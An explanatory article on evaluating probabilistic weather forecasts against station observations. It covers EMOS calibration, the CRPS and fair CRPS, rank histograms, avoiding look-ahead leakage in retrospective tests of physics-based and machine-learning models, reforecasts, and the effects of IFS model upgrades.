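# Evaluating probabilistic weather forecasts against station observations: operational conditions and held-out years

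## Probabilistic forecasts, station measurements and the scores that compare them

A probabilistic weather forecast assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes instead of predicting a single one. For the temperature at an airport at noon tomorrow, it might give a 50% chance of more than 10 °C and a 7% chance of more than 13 °C. The full set of these probabilities, one for every threshold, is a predictive distribution. At noon the airport's thermometer records a single temperature. Meteorologists use the term "forecast verification" for comparing the predictive distribution with that measurement.

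A single measurement is little evidence of whether a forecast was good. If the thermometer shows 13.5 °C, the forecast may still have been good, because events with a 7% probability should happen about one time in fourteen. Evaluators therefore collect many forecasts and the measurements that followed, often from hundreds of stations over a year or more, and summarise them with scores and diagrams.

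The issue time is when a centre makes the forecast, the valid time is the moment the forecast is about, and the lead time is the interval between them. A forecast issued at 00:00 on Monday for 12:00 on Wednesday has a lead time of 60 hours. Errors generally grow with lead time, so evaluators usually report scores separately for each lead time.

### Ensembles, analyses and stations

Most probabilistic forecasts start from an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same valid time. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes the usual method. A weather centre makes slightly different versions of its best estimate of the current atmosphere, runs a numerical model forward from each version, and treats the results as a sample from the distribution of future weather. The forecast is fairly certain only where the ensemble members stay close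 together. Some machine-learning weather models now produce ensembles too.

The best estimate at the start of that recipe is an analysis, a gridded picture of the atmosphere that a centre makes in near real time from observations and a short forecast. A reanalysis is a gridded reconstruction of past weather, made later with one fixed system. The best known is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

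Either product can serve as the reference for a forecast, and both are convenient because they have a value at every grid point and no gaps. But they are also partly model output. Where observations are sparse, an analysis depends heavily on the short forecast used to produce it, so a forecast from the same model can agree with the analysis and share its errors. A grid value also represents an area of many square kilometres, while a farmer or an airport needs the temperature at one place. Station measurements come closer to meeting that need, so evaluators use them alongside gridded analyses.

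Station measurements also contain errors. *Forecast verification*, a reference website that meteorologists maintain, lists random and systematic instrument errors, sampling errors, and errors of representativeness, such as when a thermometer in a valley is a poor guide to temperatures in the surrounding hills. Its contributors concede that most evaluators ignore these errors, "rightly or wrongly", and consider this acceptable when the errors are much smaller than those of the forecast. That is more likely to be the case for a forecast ten days ahead than for one six hours ahead.

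### Post-processing with EMOS

Raw ensembles are often biased, for example too cold at a given station. They are also often underdispersed, meaning the members lie too close together, so the measurement falls outside their range too often. Post-processing is a statistical correction for such faults, learned from past pairs of forecasts and observations.

The standard method for temperature is ensemble model output statistics, or EMOS. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, introduced it in 2005. In its simplest form EMOS replaces the ensemble with a normal distribution,

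N(a + b × ensemble mean, c + d × ensemble variance),

where the first entry is the mean of the distribution and the second its variance. The coefficients a and b remove bias. The coefficients c and d, neither of which may be negative, turn the spread of the ensemble into a realistic uncertainty. Suppose the ensemble mean is 9 °C and the ensemble variance 1.5 °C², and past pairs have led to a = 1, b = 1, c = 1 and d = 2. The predictive distribution then has mean 10 °C and variance 4 °C², that is, a standard deviation of 2 °C.

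The original version gives each member its own weight instead of the single b. This suits an ensemble whose members come from identifiably different sources, such as the five-member University of Washington ensemble on which Gneiting and colleagues tested the method. Using only the ensemble mean made their scores up to 7% worse. In many other ensembles the members are exchangeable, meaning that member 7 today has no particular connection to member 7 yesterday, so separate weights would have no meaning.

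A computer searches for the coefficients that give the best average score over a set of training pairs. Gneiting and colleagues used the 40 most recent days with both forecasts and observations, and refitted the coefficients for every forecast day. *COBASE* (2025), a paper on post-processing several variables or places jointly, uses the same scheme with 30 days. Because the search fits the coefficients to the training pairs, the score on those pairs is a poor guide to the score on new ones.

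The variance formula adapts to how well the ensemble spread predicts the size of the errors. If the two are unrelated, the search drives d towards zero and the predictive distribution has the same width every day. In the Washington data, for example, d was 0.00 to two decimals for forecasts issued on 25 May 2000. The correlation between ensemble variance and squared error was only 0.11 over the preceding training window, against 0.33 for the whole half-year.

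That test covered 48-hour forecasts of sea-level pressure on 39 days. Correcting the bias of each member separately made the ensemble even more underdispersed. EMOS, which also corrects the spread, had an average score 16% better than that of the bias-corrected ensemble, on a measure defined below. Its intervals were sometimes narrower than those of the raw ensemble. For Hope Airport in British Columbia, the five members ran from 1003.7 to 1016.8 millibars, a range that should contain the observation two times in three. The EMOS interval with the same nominal probability ran from 1007.3 to 1011.9 millibars.

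ECMWF reported in 2015 that EMOS gave the best results of the calibration methods it had tried for station forecasts, and *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (2026) still uses it as a benchmark. The normal distribution does not suit every variable. Wind speed, for example, cannot be negative and has a long upper tail, so statisticians use another distribution, such as a log-normal or a normal cut off at zero.

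### Proper scores and the CRPS

A scoring rule compares a predictive distribution with the value that occurred and returns one number, here a penalty, so lower is better. Its most important property is propriety, which Gneiting and Raftery (2005) set out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. A rule is proper if a forecaster who believes in a distribution F gets the best expected score by issuing F, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score.

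Some plausible scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting a probability they don't believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a 70% chance and must issue a probability p. If the penalty is the absolute difference between p and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p, which is lowest at p = 1, so the forecaster does best by announcing certain rain. If the penalty is the squared difference, the expected penalty is lowest at p = 0.7, the probability the forecaster believes. This squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and its outcome is called the Brier score.

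The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends the Brier score from one event to a whole distribution. Let F(x) be the forecast probability of a value no higher than x, and let y be the observation. Then

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} is 0 for thresholds below the observation and 1 from the observation upwards. The integrand is the Brier score for the event "no higher than x", and the integral adds it up over every threshold. Plotted on a chart, the forecast is a curve rising from 0 to 1 and the observation is a vertical step; the CRPS is the area between them after squaring the gap at each point. It has the unit of the measurement, and for a forecast that names a single value it equals the absolute error.

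For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral has a closed form:

CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ], with z = (y − μ)/σ.

Here Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. The EMOS forecast above has a mean of 10 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. If the station reports 13 °C, then z = 1.5, Φ(z) ≈ 0.933 and φ(z) ≈ 0.130. The bracket is 1.300 + 0.259 − 0.564 ≈ 0.994, and multiplying it by the standard deviation gives a CRPS of about 1.99 °C.

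Changing the standard deviation shows what the score measures. All three forecasts below have a mean of 10 °C.

| Standard deviation | CRPS if the station reports 13 °C | CRPS if it reports 10 °C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 °C | 2.44 °C | 0.23 °C |
| 2 °C | 1.99 °C | 0.47 °C |
| 3 °C | 1.81 °C | 0.70 °C |

The narrow forecast has the lowest penalty when it is right and the highest when it misses. Over many days, the forecaster whose stated uncertainty matches the actual errors has the lowest average penalty.

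An alternative to the CRPS is the logarithmic score, minus the logarithm of the predictive density at the observed value. For a normal forecast, the logarithmic score grows with the square of the standardised error z and the CRPS only in proportion to it, so a few bad misses can dominate an average logarithmic score. Gneiting and colleagues therefore preferred the CRPS for fitting as well as evaluation. When they fitted EMOS for temperature by maximum likelihood, which amounts to minimising the logarithmic score, intervals meant to contain 66.7% of observations contained 72.7%, compared with 68.6% when they minimised the CRPS. However, the CRPS is less sensitive to the shape of a distribution. In *Verification*, Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017) simulated data from a normal distribution and compared forecast distributions of several shapes fitted to training samples. Over 1,000 cases, the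 average CRPS ranked a log-normal forecast ahead of the fitted normal one, while the logarithmic score ranked them correctly. They advise reporting more than one score.

An average CRPS of 1.2 °C is hard to interpret alone, because temperature is easier to forecast at a mild maritime station than at a continental one. A skill score measures the improvement over a reference forecast. For a penalty whose perfect value is zero, the skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's average penalty to the reference's. A skill score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the reference, and negative values are worse. A weak reference can make even a poor method look skilful. Common references are persistence (the latest observation continues) and climatology (the distribution of past values for the place and season).

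### Scoring an ensemble fairly

A raw ensemble has no formula for F, only M members x₁, …, x_M. The usual approach gives each member probability 1/M, and the integral then reduces to

CRPS = (1/M) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

The first term is the average distance from the members to the observation. The second, which is subtracted from the first, increases with the spread of the members. With members at 8, 10 and 12 °C and an observation of 13 °C, the first term is 3 °C, the second is 16/18 ≈ 0.89 °C, and the score is 2.11 °C.

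This version of the score depends on the number of ensemble members, M. Suppose the members and the observation all come from the same normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 °C, which is as good as an ensemble can be. The expected score is then 0.56 × (1 + 1/M) °C, which is 0.62 °C for 10 members and 0.58 °C for 50. The larger ensemble looks 7% better even though both are drawn from the same distribution. *Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* (2025), which tests a machine-learning method for station forecasts, warns about this effect when comparing ensembles of different sizes.

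The formula also gives the best expected score to ensembles with too little spread, as Ferro showed in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* (2014). If the observations have a standard deviation of 1, a well-calibrated ensemble should be drawn from a distribution with the same standard deviation. But the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when that standard deviation is only 0.38 for two members, 0.63 for four and 0.79 for eight. The same calculation gives 0.96 for 50 members. A developer who tunes a small ensemble on the ordinary formula will therefore make it overconfident.

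The fair CRPS corrects this by replacing 2M² in the second term with 2M(M − 1). This leaves out each member's zero distance to itself, which the ordinary formula includes when it averages the distances between members. In the three-member example, the second term becomes 16/12 ≈ 1.33 and the score 1.67 °C. The expected value of the fair CRPS doesn't depend on M, and it is lowest when the members and the observation come from the same distribution.

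*Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) points out, however, that the correction requires the members to be independent draws from one distribution, and that otherwise the adjusted score is no longer fair for a finite ensemble. A neural network that adjusts each member using the others can break this condition. This matters more than it did in 2014, because developers now train post-processing networks and whole weather models on these scores.

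Which version to report depends on the purpose. *Ensemble forecasts*, in the documentation for the scoringrules software library, explains that the ordinary formula is the default because someone who must act on a forecast has only the members, not the distribution behind them. The fair score is better for comparing systems with different numbers of members. The choice often does not change the ranking. When Ferro rescored two seasonal rainfall forecasts, the correction lowered the CRPS by about 5% and left their order the same.

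### Calibration, sharpness and histograms

An average score does not show what is wrong with a forecast, so evaluators assess calibration and sharpness separately. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 30% of the events given a 30% probability should happen. Sharpness is how narrow the predictive distributions are, and it depends only on the forecasts. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery say the aim is to make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

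The standard check of calibration uses the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the predictive cumulative probability at the observed value, F(y). For the forecast with mean 10 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, an observation of 13 °C has a PIT value of 0.93. The evaluator computes one PIT value per case, sorts the values into 10 or 20 bins of equal width, and checks whether the histogram is flat. If the forecasts are calibrated, each of 10 bins should contain a tenth of the values.

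The equivalent for an ensemble is the rank histogram. Training material from UCAR, the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research in the United States, uses the example of a 72-hour temperature forecast with 10 members. Sorted from lowest to highest, the members divide the temperature scale into 11 bins. If they range from 40 °F to 54 °F, one bin is below 40 °F, nine are between neighbouring members and one is above 54 °F. Each observation falls into one bin, and over a month or a season each bin should collect about one eleventh of the observations.

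Departures from flatness have typical causes:

- A U shape, with too many cases at both ends, usually means that the distributions are too narrow.
- A hump in the middle means that they are too wide.
- A slope means bias. If the forecasts are too warm, the observations fall low in the distribution and the left-hand bins are too full.

These readings can go wrong. Hamill showed in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) that a U shape can also come from conditional bias. If forecasts are too warm in winter and too cold in summer, the rank histograms for the two seasons slope in opposite directions, and pooling the year combines them into a U even if the spread is right. Measurement errors have a similar effect because they scatter the observations more widely than the true values. One remedy is to add random noise of the same size to the ensemble members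 before ranking. Gneiting and colleagues found that this made almost no difference in the Washington data, but it can matter a good deal where instrument errors are large relative to the ensemble spread.

A flat histogram does not prove that a forecast is useful. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery showed this with 10,000 simulated cases. In each case they drew a number μ, representing the current state of the atmosphere, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They then drew an observation from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knew μ and issued the distribution from which the observation was drawn. A climatological forecaster ignored μ and always issued a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, the long-run distribution of the observations.

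Both histograms were flat. The 90% intervals contained 90.0% of the observations for the ideal forecaster and 90.7% for the climatological forecaster. But the climatological forecaster's intervals were wider (4.65 units against 3.29), and its average CRPS was worse (0.78 against 0.56). The climatological forecaster is like someone who issues the long-term distribution of July temperatures on every day of July. The stated probabilities will be right over many years, but they won't help anyone predict which days will be hot and which will be cool.

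Errors can also cancel in a pooled histogram. The same simulation included a forecaster, modelled on an example of Hamill's, who passed each case at random to one of three students. One always aimed too high, one always aimed too low, and the third made the distribution too wide. Every forecast was wrong, but the pooled histogram was still almost perfectly flat. The CRPS, at 0.61, distinguished this forecaster from the ideal one. Histograms for each season or group of stations can expose such errors when the groups differ in their bias, but they would not have done so here because the students were assigned at random.

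All these tools take the same input, a list of predictive distributions paired with the values later observed. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery adopt the principle that assessment should rest only on these pairs, regardless of where the forecasts came from. This principle is sound for forecasts issued before the event, but most evaluations run a method over past years whose weather is already on record, and there the origin of the forecasts matters a great deal. A model that has used measurements from after the issue time, or data from the test year, can have a low CRPS and a flat histogram and still do badly next winter. An evaluation must therefore meet further conditions for its score to be a good guide to how the forecasts will perform in use.

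## Reproducing what was known when the forecast was issued

A retrospective forecast is one that an evaluator makes for a past date from archived data. Its score will indicate performance in daily use only if the forecast uses no information that reached the forecaster after its issue time.

This rule is easy to break because archives usually sort data by the time the data describe rather than by when they arrived. Suppose a station takes a pressure reading at 11:50, the report reaches the weather centre at 12:20, and someone corrects it three months later. The archive will show the corrected value under 11:50, but a retrospective forecast issued at 12:00 must not use either the original report or the correction. If the archive doesn't record arrival times, the evaluator has to assume a typical delay for each type of report.

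The same rule applies to the model's initial state and version, any post-processing coefficients and the reference climatology.

Centres label a forecast with the time of its initial state, not the time they issue it. Published lead times usually count from that label, although users receive the forecast later. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for global forecasts, reports that ECMWF's main physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), delivers its output 5.75 to 7 hours after the labelled time. The forecast labelled 00 UTC (Coordinated Universal Time) therefore arrives between 05:45 and 07:00 UTC. It may legitimately include observations from 02 UTC, but nobody could have used it to predict the weather at 02 UTC.

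### Later observations in a reanalysis

To make an analysis, a centre adjusts a short forecast to fit the observations from a time window. For the operational IFS, this window ends three hours after the labelled time. ERA5 uses longer windows, from 21 to 09 UTC and from 09 to 21 UTC, so its state for 00 UTC draws on observations made as late as 09 UTC. By then, users have had the operational forecast labelled 00 UTC for at least two hours. ERA5 is also not available in real time, so no forecaster could start a forecast from it.

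A six-hour forecast that starts from ERA5 at 00 UTC predicts the weather at 06 UTC, but observations from 06 UTC have already influenced its initial state. If the evaluator also scores it against ERA5, the start and the target come from the same assimilation window, and a machine-learning model only has to imitate the IFS version that connects them. The next six hours cross into a new window and are harder to predict. Rasp and colleagues saw this effect in *WeatherBench 2*, where the scores of the machine-learning models zigzagged every six hours relative to those of the IFS.

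Google DeepMind measured the advantage with its machine-learning model GraphCast. Forecasts that started from ERA5 at 00 and 12 UTC, with nine hours of look-ahead, had a root-mean-square error (RMSE) up to 5% lower than forecasts that started at 06 and 18 UTC, with three hours. That is a large difference in this field. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, equate a medium-range improvement of roughly 5% with about six hours of extra lead time.

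Starting forecasts only at 06 and 18 UTC would reduce the look-ahead but create another imbalance, because ECMWF's operational analyses for those hours go through fewer assimilation cycles than those for 00 and 12 UTC. Some baseline forecasts also exist only for 00 and 12 UTC, and *WeatherBench 2* used only those hours.

In the operational archive, ECMWF's official analysis includes an extra surface step that the forecast's initial state lacks, which mainly changes surface temperature. For a retrospective forecast of station temperature, the archived forecast at hour zero is therefore closer to the model's actual starting state.

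### What makes a comparison fair

Early studies of machine-learning weather models typically started them from ERA5, as Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*. ERA5 uses observations made after the forecast start time, which the operational IFS forecasts in the comparison did not have. In *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting*, Ben Bouallègue, Clare and colleagues (2023) removed this difference by starting Pangu-Weather, Huawei's machine-learning model, from the same operational analysis as the IFS. They ran it on ECMWF's computers for forecasts from March 2022 to February 2023, and also ran it from ERA5.

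For roughly the first four days, depending on the variable and region, Pangu-Weather generally did better when started from the operational analysis than from ERA5, even though the look-ahead should favour ERA5. The operational analysis has a grid spacing of 9 km and comes from a recent version of the IFS, while ERA5 has a spacing of about 30 km and uses a version from 2016. Part of the result may come from the scoring, because the forecasts were scored against the operational analysis itself, which favours forecasts that start from it, especially in the first days. In *WeatherBench 2*, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast had very similar scores with operational and ERA5 starts.

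So look-ahead does not explain away the good results of the early machine-learning models. When both started from the same analysis, Pangu-Weather matched the RMSE of the IFS beyond day three in the northern winter of 2022/23. Running the operational version was the only way to find this out, because the two differences between the analyses, later observations and coarser detail, have opposite effects.

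Starting both models from the same operational analysis does not make the comparison fair in every respect. Pangu-Weather was trained on ERA5 fields at 28 km, so the operational analysis differed from its training data, and its score reflects both the quality of the model and the effect of this mismatch. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues acknowledge that a better configuration would continue the training on operational analyses. The IFS had no such mismatch, because each operational analysis is produced partly from an earlier IFS forecast. The IFS also ran at a much finer resolution.

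One answer is to hold more conditions equal. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues ran the IFS at about the resolution of Pangu-Weather. This clearly worsened its two-day temperature forecasts at the 850 hPa pressure level, about 1.5 km up, but made little difference at six days. ECMWF has also started the 2016 version of the IFS from ERA5, which gives a physics-based forecast with the same look-ahead and nearly the same grid as the machine-learning models. Such experiments show where a difference in skill comes from. But these IFS runs are weaker than the forecast ECMWF issues, so a model that outperforms them may still be the worse choice for a user.

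The other answer is to compare complete systems, each with the best inputs it would have in daily use. *WeatherBench 2* does this, treating the choice of input data as part of the system. For station forecasts, a complete physics-based system includes post-processing, which can improve the CRPS by up to 20%. A machine-learning model partly learns this correction during training, so Rasp and colleagues suggest that the fair comparison is with a post-processed physics-based forecast. Bröcker and colleagues want the field to agree on a framework for such comparisons, and warn that differences in training data may prevent direct ones. Complete systems should be compared to predict performance in use, and the matched experiments should be used for diagnosis.

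### Data latency and the 14 UTC timetable

An operational analysis is several hours old before anyone can use it. The analysis for 06 UTC uses observations up to 09 UTC, and ECMWF needs about three more hours to produce and publish it. It is the latest available from about 12 UTC until the next appears at about 18 UTC. A model that depends on these analyses therefore starts from a state 6 to 12 hours old.

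WeatherNext 3, a machine-learning model from Google, issues a global forecast every hour and makes up part of this delay with images from geostationary satellites, which arrive within about an hour. Rasp and colleagues give the inputs for a run at 14 UTC:

- The newest satellite mosaic shows 13 UTC. The run takes the six hourly mosaics from 08 to 13 UTC.
- The newest analysis describes 06 UTC.
- The run needs an atmospheric state for 08 UTC, for which ECMWF makes no analysis. It uses the two-hour IFS forecast that started at 06 UTC.

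The developers trained the model on the same kind of substitute, filling the gaps between analyses with IFS forecasts up to five hours ahead.

A retrospective test of the 14 UTC run would be wrong to use the ERA5 state for 12 UTC, because that state contains observations made until 21 UTC, seven hours after the run. The mistake is easy to make because ERA5 has a state for every hour, and 12 UTC is closer to the time of the run. The operational analysis for 12 UTC would be wrong too, because its observation window was still open at 14 UTC.

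Delays also make a forecast's nominal lead time longer than the warning a user gets. Suppose someone must decide at 16 UTC whether it will rain at 18 UTC. The user has two hours of warning, but the newest WeatherNext 3 forecast available is labelled 09 UTC, so its nominal lead time is nine hours. If the model ran only every six hours, the newest forecast would be labelled 06 UTC and its nominal lead time would be twelve hours. When Rasp and colleagues scored rain forecasts by the warning users actually get, hourly runs gained two to three hours of lead time over six-hourly runs of the same model. Scores by nominal lead time hide this gain. They also include six-hour forecasts, which the developers remark no one ever uses, because the valid time has passed or nearly passed when the forecast arrives.

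### Post-processing coefficients and the reference climatology

A forecast can be used to train a post-processing correction only once its observation has arrived, so the newest usable forecast is older at longer lead times. *Probabilistic Forecast Calibration Using ECMWF and GFS Ensemble Reforecasts. Part II* (Hamill, Hagedorn and Whitaker, 2008) trained its rainfall corrections on the 30 most recent usable forecasts at each lead time. For a forecast issued on 1 October, a one-day correction could use forecasts issued from 1 to 30 September. A six-day correction had to use those issued from 27 August to 25 September, because the observation for a six-day forecast issued on 26 September did not yet exist.

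A program that trains its correction on the last 30 days for every lead time makes an error that is hard to spot. The six-day correction would use measurements taken up to five days after the issue time, which reflect the weather pattern it is supposed to predict. The same error is even harder to spot when a developer normalises inputs with a mean from the whole archive, or fills a gap in a station record by interpolating between the readings before and after it.

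The reference climatology should also use only data that was available when the forecast was issued. For its test on 2020, *WeatherBench 2* uses ERA5 data from 1990 to 2019, and its probabilistic climatology treats those 30 years as a 30-member ensemble. If 2020 were one of them, one member would always equal the value that occurred. For normally distributed values with a standard deviation of 1 °C, the expected CRPS of a 30-member climatology is 0.58 °C without this leak and 0.55 °C with it. The leak lowers the reference's CRPS by about 6%, which makes the forecast being tested look less skilful than it is.

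Rasp and colleagues used only earlier years for their reference and did not adjust for warming over those 30 years, so the reference is somewhat too cold for 2020 and too easy to beat for temperature. A shorter or detrended record would reduce this problem without using later data.

Retrospective tests sometimes use data from later years. In *AIFS-SUBS*, Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts up to six weeks ahead on the years 2007 to 2011. They measured each year's anomalies against a climatology from the other four years, which included later years for every year except 2011. This method avoids bias when the test period is this short. For their real-time forecasts, they used the 20 preceding years, because data from later years did not yet exist.

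### From reforecasts to live forecasts

ECMWF upgrades the IFS about once or twice a year, so an archive of live forecasts mixes model versions whose biases may differ. Reforecasts solve this by running one version over many past years. They matter most for rare events. Hamill and colleagues found that for light rain, corrections based on 30 days of live forecasts were nearly as skilful as those based on 20 years of weekly reforecasts, but for heavy rain they were much less skilful.

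Reforecasts are the right way to test how this year's model will do next winter, even though a reforecast for 2010 may use a model that no one had in 2010. For the test to be valid, the model must have no information about the weather of 2010 beyond its initial state. A physics-based model nearly meets this condition, although its developers may have tuned it on cases from that year. A machine-learning model trained on data from 2010 does not meet it.

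Even with the same model version, reforecasts differ from live forecasts in ways that affect a correction. Reforecasts usually start from a reanalysis, so biases that come from the initial state can differ from those in live forecasts. For example, Hamill and colleagues used reforecasts that started from ERA-40, an older ECMWF reanalysis, while live forecasts from the same model version started from an operational analysis made with a more advanced method.

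Reforecasts also tend to have fewer members than operational forecasts. The mean of a small ensemble is noisier, and a correction such as EMOS includes this noise in its estimate of the uncertainty. If members and observations come from the same distribution with variance σ², the error of the mean of M members has variance σ²(1 + 1/M). A correction fitted to 11-member means and applied to 51-member means will therefore give a standard deviation about 3% too large, other things being equal.

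Feik, Lerch and Stühmer (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks and Spatial Information Learning for Post-Processing Ensemble Weather Forecasts*, tested the transfer on temperature forecasts for 122 European stations. They trained several corrections on 11-member ECMWF reforecasts from 1997 to 2013, then applied them to reforecasts from 2014 to 2017 and to daily 51-member live forecasts from 2017 and 2018. Of the two methods in the table, the standard network treats each station separately, and the graph network also uses information from stations within 100 km. Coverage is the share of observations inside the prediction interval. The intended share depends on the number of members and is 83.3% for the reforecasts and 96.2% for the live forecasts.

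| Lead time and method | CRPS, reforecasts | CRPS, live | Coverage, reforecasts | Coverage, live |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 h, raw ensemble | 1.20 °C | 1.12 °C | 38.9% | 56.1% |
| 24 h, standard network | 0.65 °C | 0.61 °C | 78.4% | 94.9% |
| 24 h, graph network | 0.63 °C | 0.60 °C | 79.4% | 95.0% |
| 120 h, raw ensemble | 1.54 °C | 1.38 °C | 61.6% | 81.2% |
| 120 h, standard network | 1.19 °C | 1.11 °C | 79.5% | 95.8% |
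| 120 h, graph network | 1.17 °C | 1.09 °C | 82.3% | 96.8% |

The corrections transferred well from reforecasts to live forecasts. All scores were better on live forecasts, but the different years and the larger ensemble may account for that, so the improvement over the raw ensemble is a better measure of transfer. At 24 hours, the standard network cut the raw ensemble's CRPS by 46% on both reforecasts and live forecasts. At 120 hours, the cut was 23% on reforecasts and 20% on live forecasts. The graph network had the lowest or joint lowest CRPS at every lead time in both tests.

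Feik and colleagues trained their network on 11-member reforecasts. They split the 51 live members into four groups of 10 and one of 11, corrected each group and averaged the results, because this scored better than correcting all 51 members at once. The PIT histograms were fairly flat but had a spike at the low end and too few high values, especially for the live forecasts. This pattern is typical of forecasts that are slightly too warm. The study has no correction trained on live forecasts for comparison, so it can't show how much skill was lost by training on reforecasts.

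### Coping with model upgrades

Reforecasts take a lot of computer time. Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts*, call them the ideal solution to model upgrades but note that they compete for that time with improvements to the model, such as a finer grid. Their review covers several ways to handle upgrades with less computation.

A rolling training window, like the 30 to 40 days common for EMOS, adapts to a model upgrade automatically, but for some weeks afterwards most of its training pairs come from the old version, and forecasts often get worse during that time. Adding an indicator of the model version as a predictor makes it possible to keep the long archive instead. For rare events, a long record that spans several versions may be more useful than a short one from a single version. Demaeyer and Vannitsem have proposed a method that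 estimates the effect of a model change from a linearised version of the model, which could reduce the work of updating old forecasts.

Evaluators also need to reproduce the period just after a model upgrade. If they train a correction for the first week on reforecasts from the new version, those reforecasts must have existed that week. Otherwise the evaluation leaves out the weeks when users were served worst. Vannitsem and colleagues recommend new trials whenever the underlying model changes.

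On 12 May 2026, a large upgrade replaced cycle 49r1 of the IFS, in service since November 2024, with cycle 50r1, according to Chevallier, Clare and Lang (2026). The upgrade introduced a new ocean and sea-ice model, which Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling (2025) describe in *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1*, and coupled the ocean and atmosphere more closely in the analysis. In *Confirmation* (2026), ECMWF warned users that the changes could "critically impact your processing chains". A test on calendar 2026 pools more than four months of forecasts from the old cycle with more than seven from the new one.

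A model upgrade can invalidate a correction to rainfall forecasts. ECMWF's ecPoint method converts the rain forecast for a grid box into a distribution of what a rain gauge within the box might record. It uses a decision tree to sort each forecast into a weather type, then applies multipliers learned for that type. The top branch of the tree depends on the convective share, the fraction of the rain that the model attributes to showers and thunderstorms. According to ECMWF's *Blog from May, 2026* (2026), the upgrade to cycle 50r1 moves some of the rain and snow, usually 40%, from the part of the model that handles convection to the part that handles large-scale rain.

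Under the old cycle, a pure shower had a convective share near 1 and fell into the top class, above 0.75. With 40% of its convective rain reassigned, the same shower would have a share of about 0.6 and fall into the class below, where the old tree would apply the wrong multipliers. No error message would appear, because the input has the same name and units in both cycles. ECMWF rebuilt the trees for the new cycle, with about 1,400 final classes instead of 400, and recalibrates them at every upgrade.

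Machine-learning models that start from ECMWF's analysis face the same problem. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, found that the new analysis harmed existing versions of the AIFS, ECMWF's machine-learning model. When they did a final round of training on only the five months of prototype data they had from the new cycle, the model either overfitted or failed to learn the new analysis's behaviour, depending on the learning rate. Mixing these data with older operational data worked better.

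Whether the new AIFS looks better than the old one depends on the comparison. When each version started from its own cycle's analysis and was scored against that analysis, errors in 2-metre temperature over the Arctic were up to 30% larger in the new version. One reason is that the new analysis represents snow on sea ice more realistically, and the AIFS had not fully learned the resulting temperatures. The deterioration was less evident against observations. When both versions started from the new analysis and were scored against it, the new version did better. An upgrade changes the analysis used to start and score forecasts but leaves the station thermometers unchanged, which is a good reason to score against stations across an upgrade.

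ECMWF published test data for several months before the switch to the new cycle, and other developers used them too. The production version of WeatherNext 3 was trained on experimental data from the new cycle dating back to 20 January 2026. A retrospective trial may assume the same preparation, but only from the date the data became available.

### Two tests of replaced inputs

An evaluator who can't reconstruct every input can still replace some of them and measure the effect. *AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) did this for a method that corrects AIFS forecasts of tropical cyclone intensity. The method uses the AIFS forecast and an estimate of the storm's current position and strength. The main evaluation, on storms of 2025, took the estimate from the final storm records, which specialists compile with hindsight after a storm. *AIFS-TC* then substituted the estimates that forecasters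 had in real time.

For storms in the North Atlantic and East Pacific, the mean absolute error in maximum wind speed rose from 11.0 to 11.1 knots. For rapidly intensifying storms, it rose from 20.9 to 21.2 knots. Both increases are small compared with the uncertainty from the limited number of storms. For rapid intensification, the 95% interval ran from about 15 to 29 knots. But the figures are averages over lead times from 12 hours to seven days, which could hide a larger effect on the first day, when an error in a storm's initial strength probably matters most.

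The US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts are ready within about three hours of the labelled time, before the AIFS output for the same time exists, so the comparison put the official forecasts at a slight disadvantage. Allen and colleagues retrained their method with a 12-hour delay and found no significant change.

In *AIFS-SUBS*, by contrast, a reanalysis replaced operational data as the starting point for forecasts. Schloer and colleagues built two versions of a model that forecasts several weeks ahead. Both were trained on the ERA5 reanalysis, but one received its final training partly on operational analyses from 2020 to 2024. When both started from ERA5, the version with operational training scored slightly lower on forecasts for weeks three and four, compared over 29 weeks from August 2025 to February 2026. Schloer and colleagues attribute this to the unfamiliar starting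 conditions, since ERA5 has a coarser grid and takes its sea-surface temperatures and sea ice from outside sources.

This is weaker evidence than the storm test, because the two versions differ in their training and no one ran the same version from both kinds of analysis. It only partly matches the Pangu-Weather result, because that model did better for several days when started from an analysis it had not trained on. The experiments give no general correction for the scores of forecasts started from a reanalysis. Look-ahead tends to make a model look better and unfamiliar input tends to make its forecasts worse, and the net effect depends on the model, the lead time and the reference.

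### Checklist for the information cut-off

- Record when each input became available as well as the time it describes.
- Start each model from an analysis that its users would have had. If only a reanalysis covers the period, rerun a sample of dates from operational analyses.
- State whether lead times count from the labelled time or from delivery.
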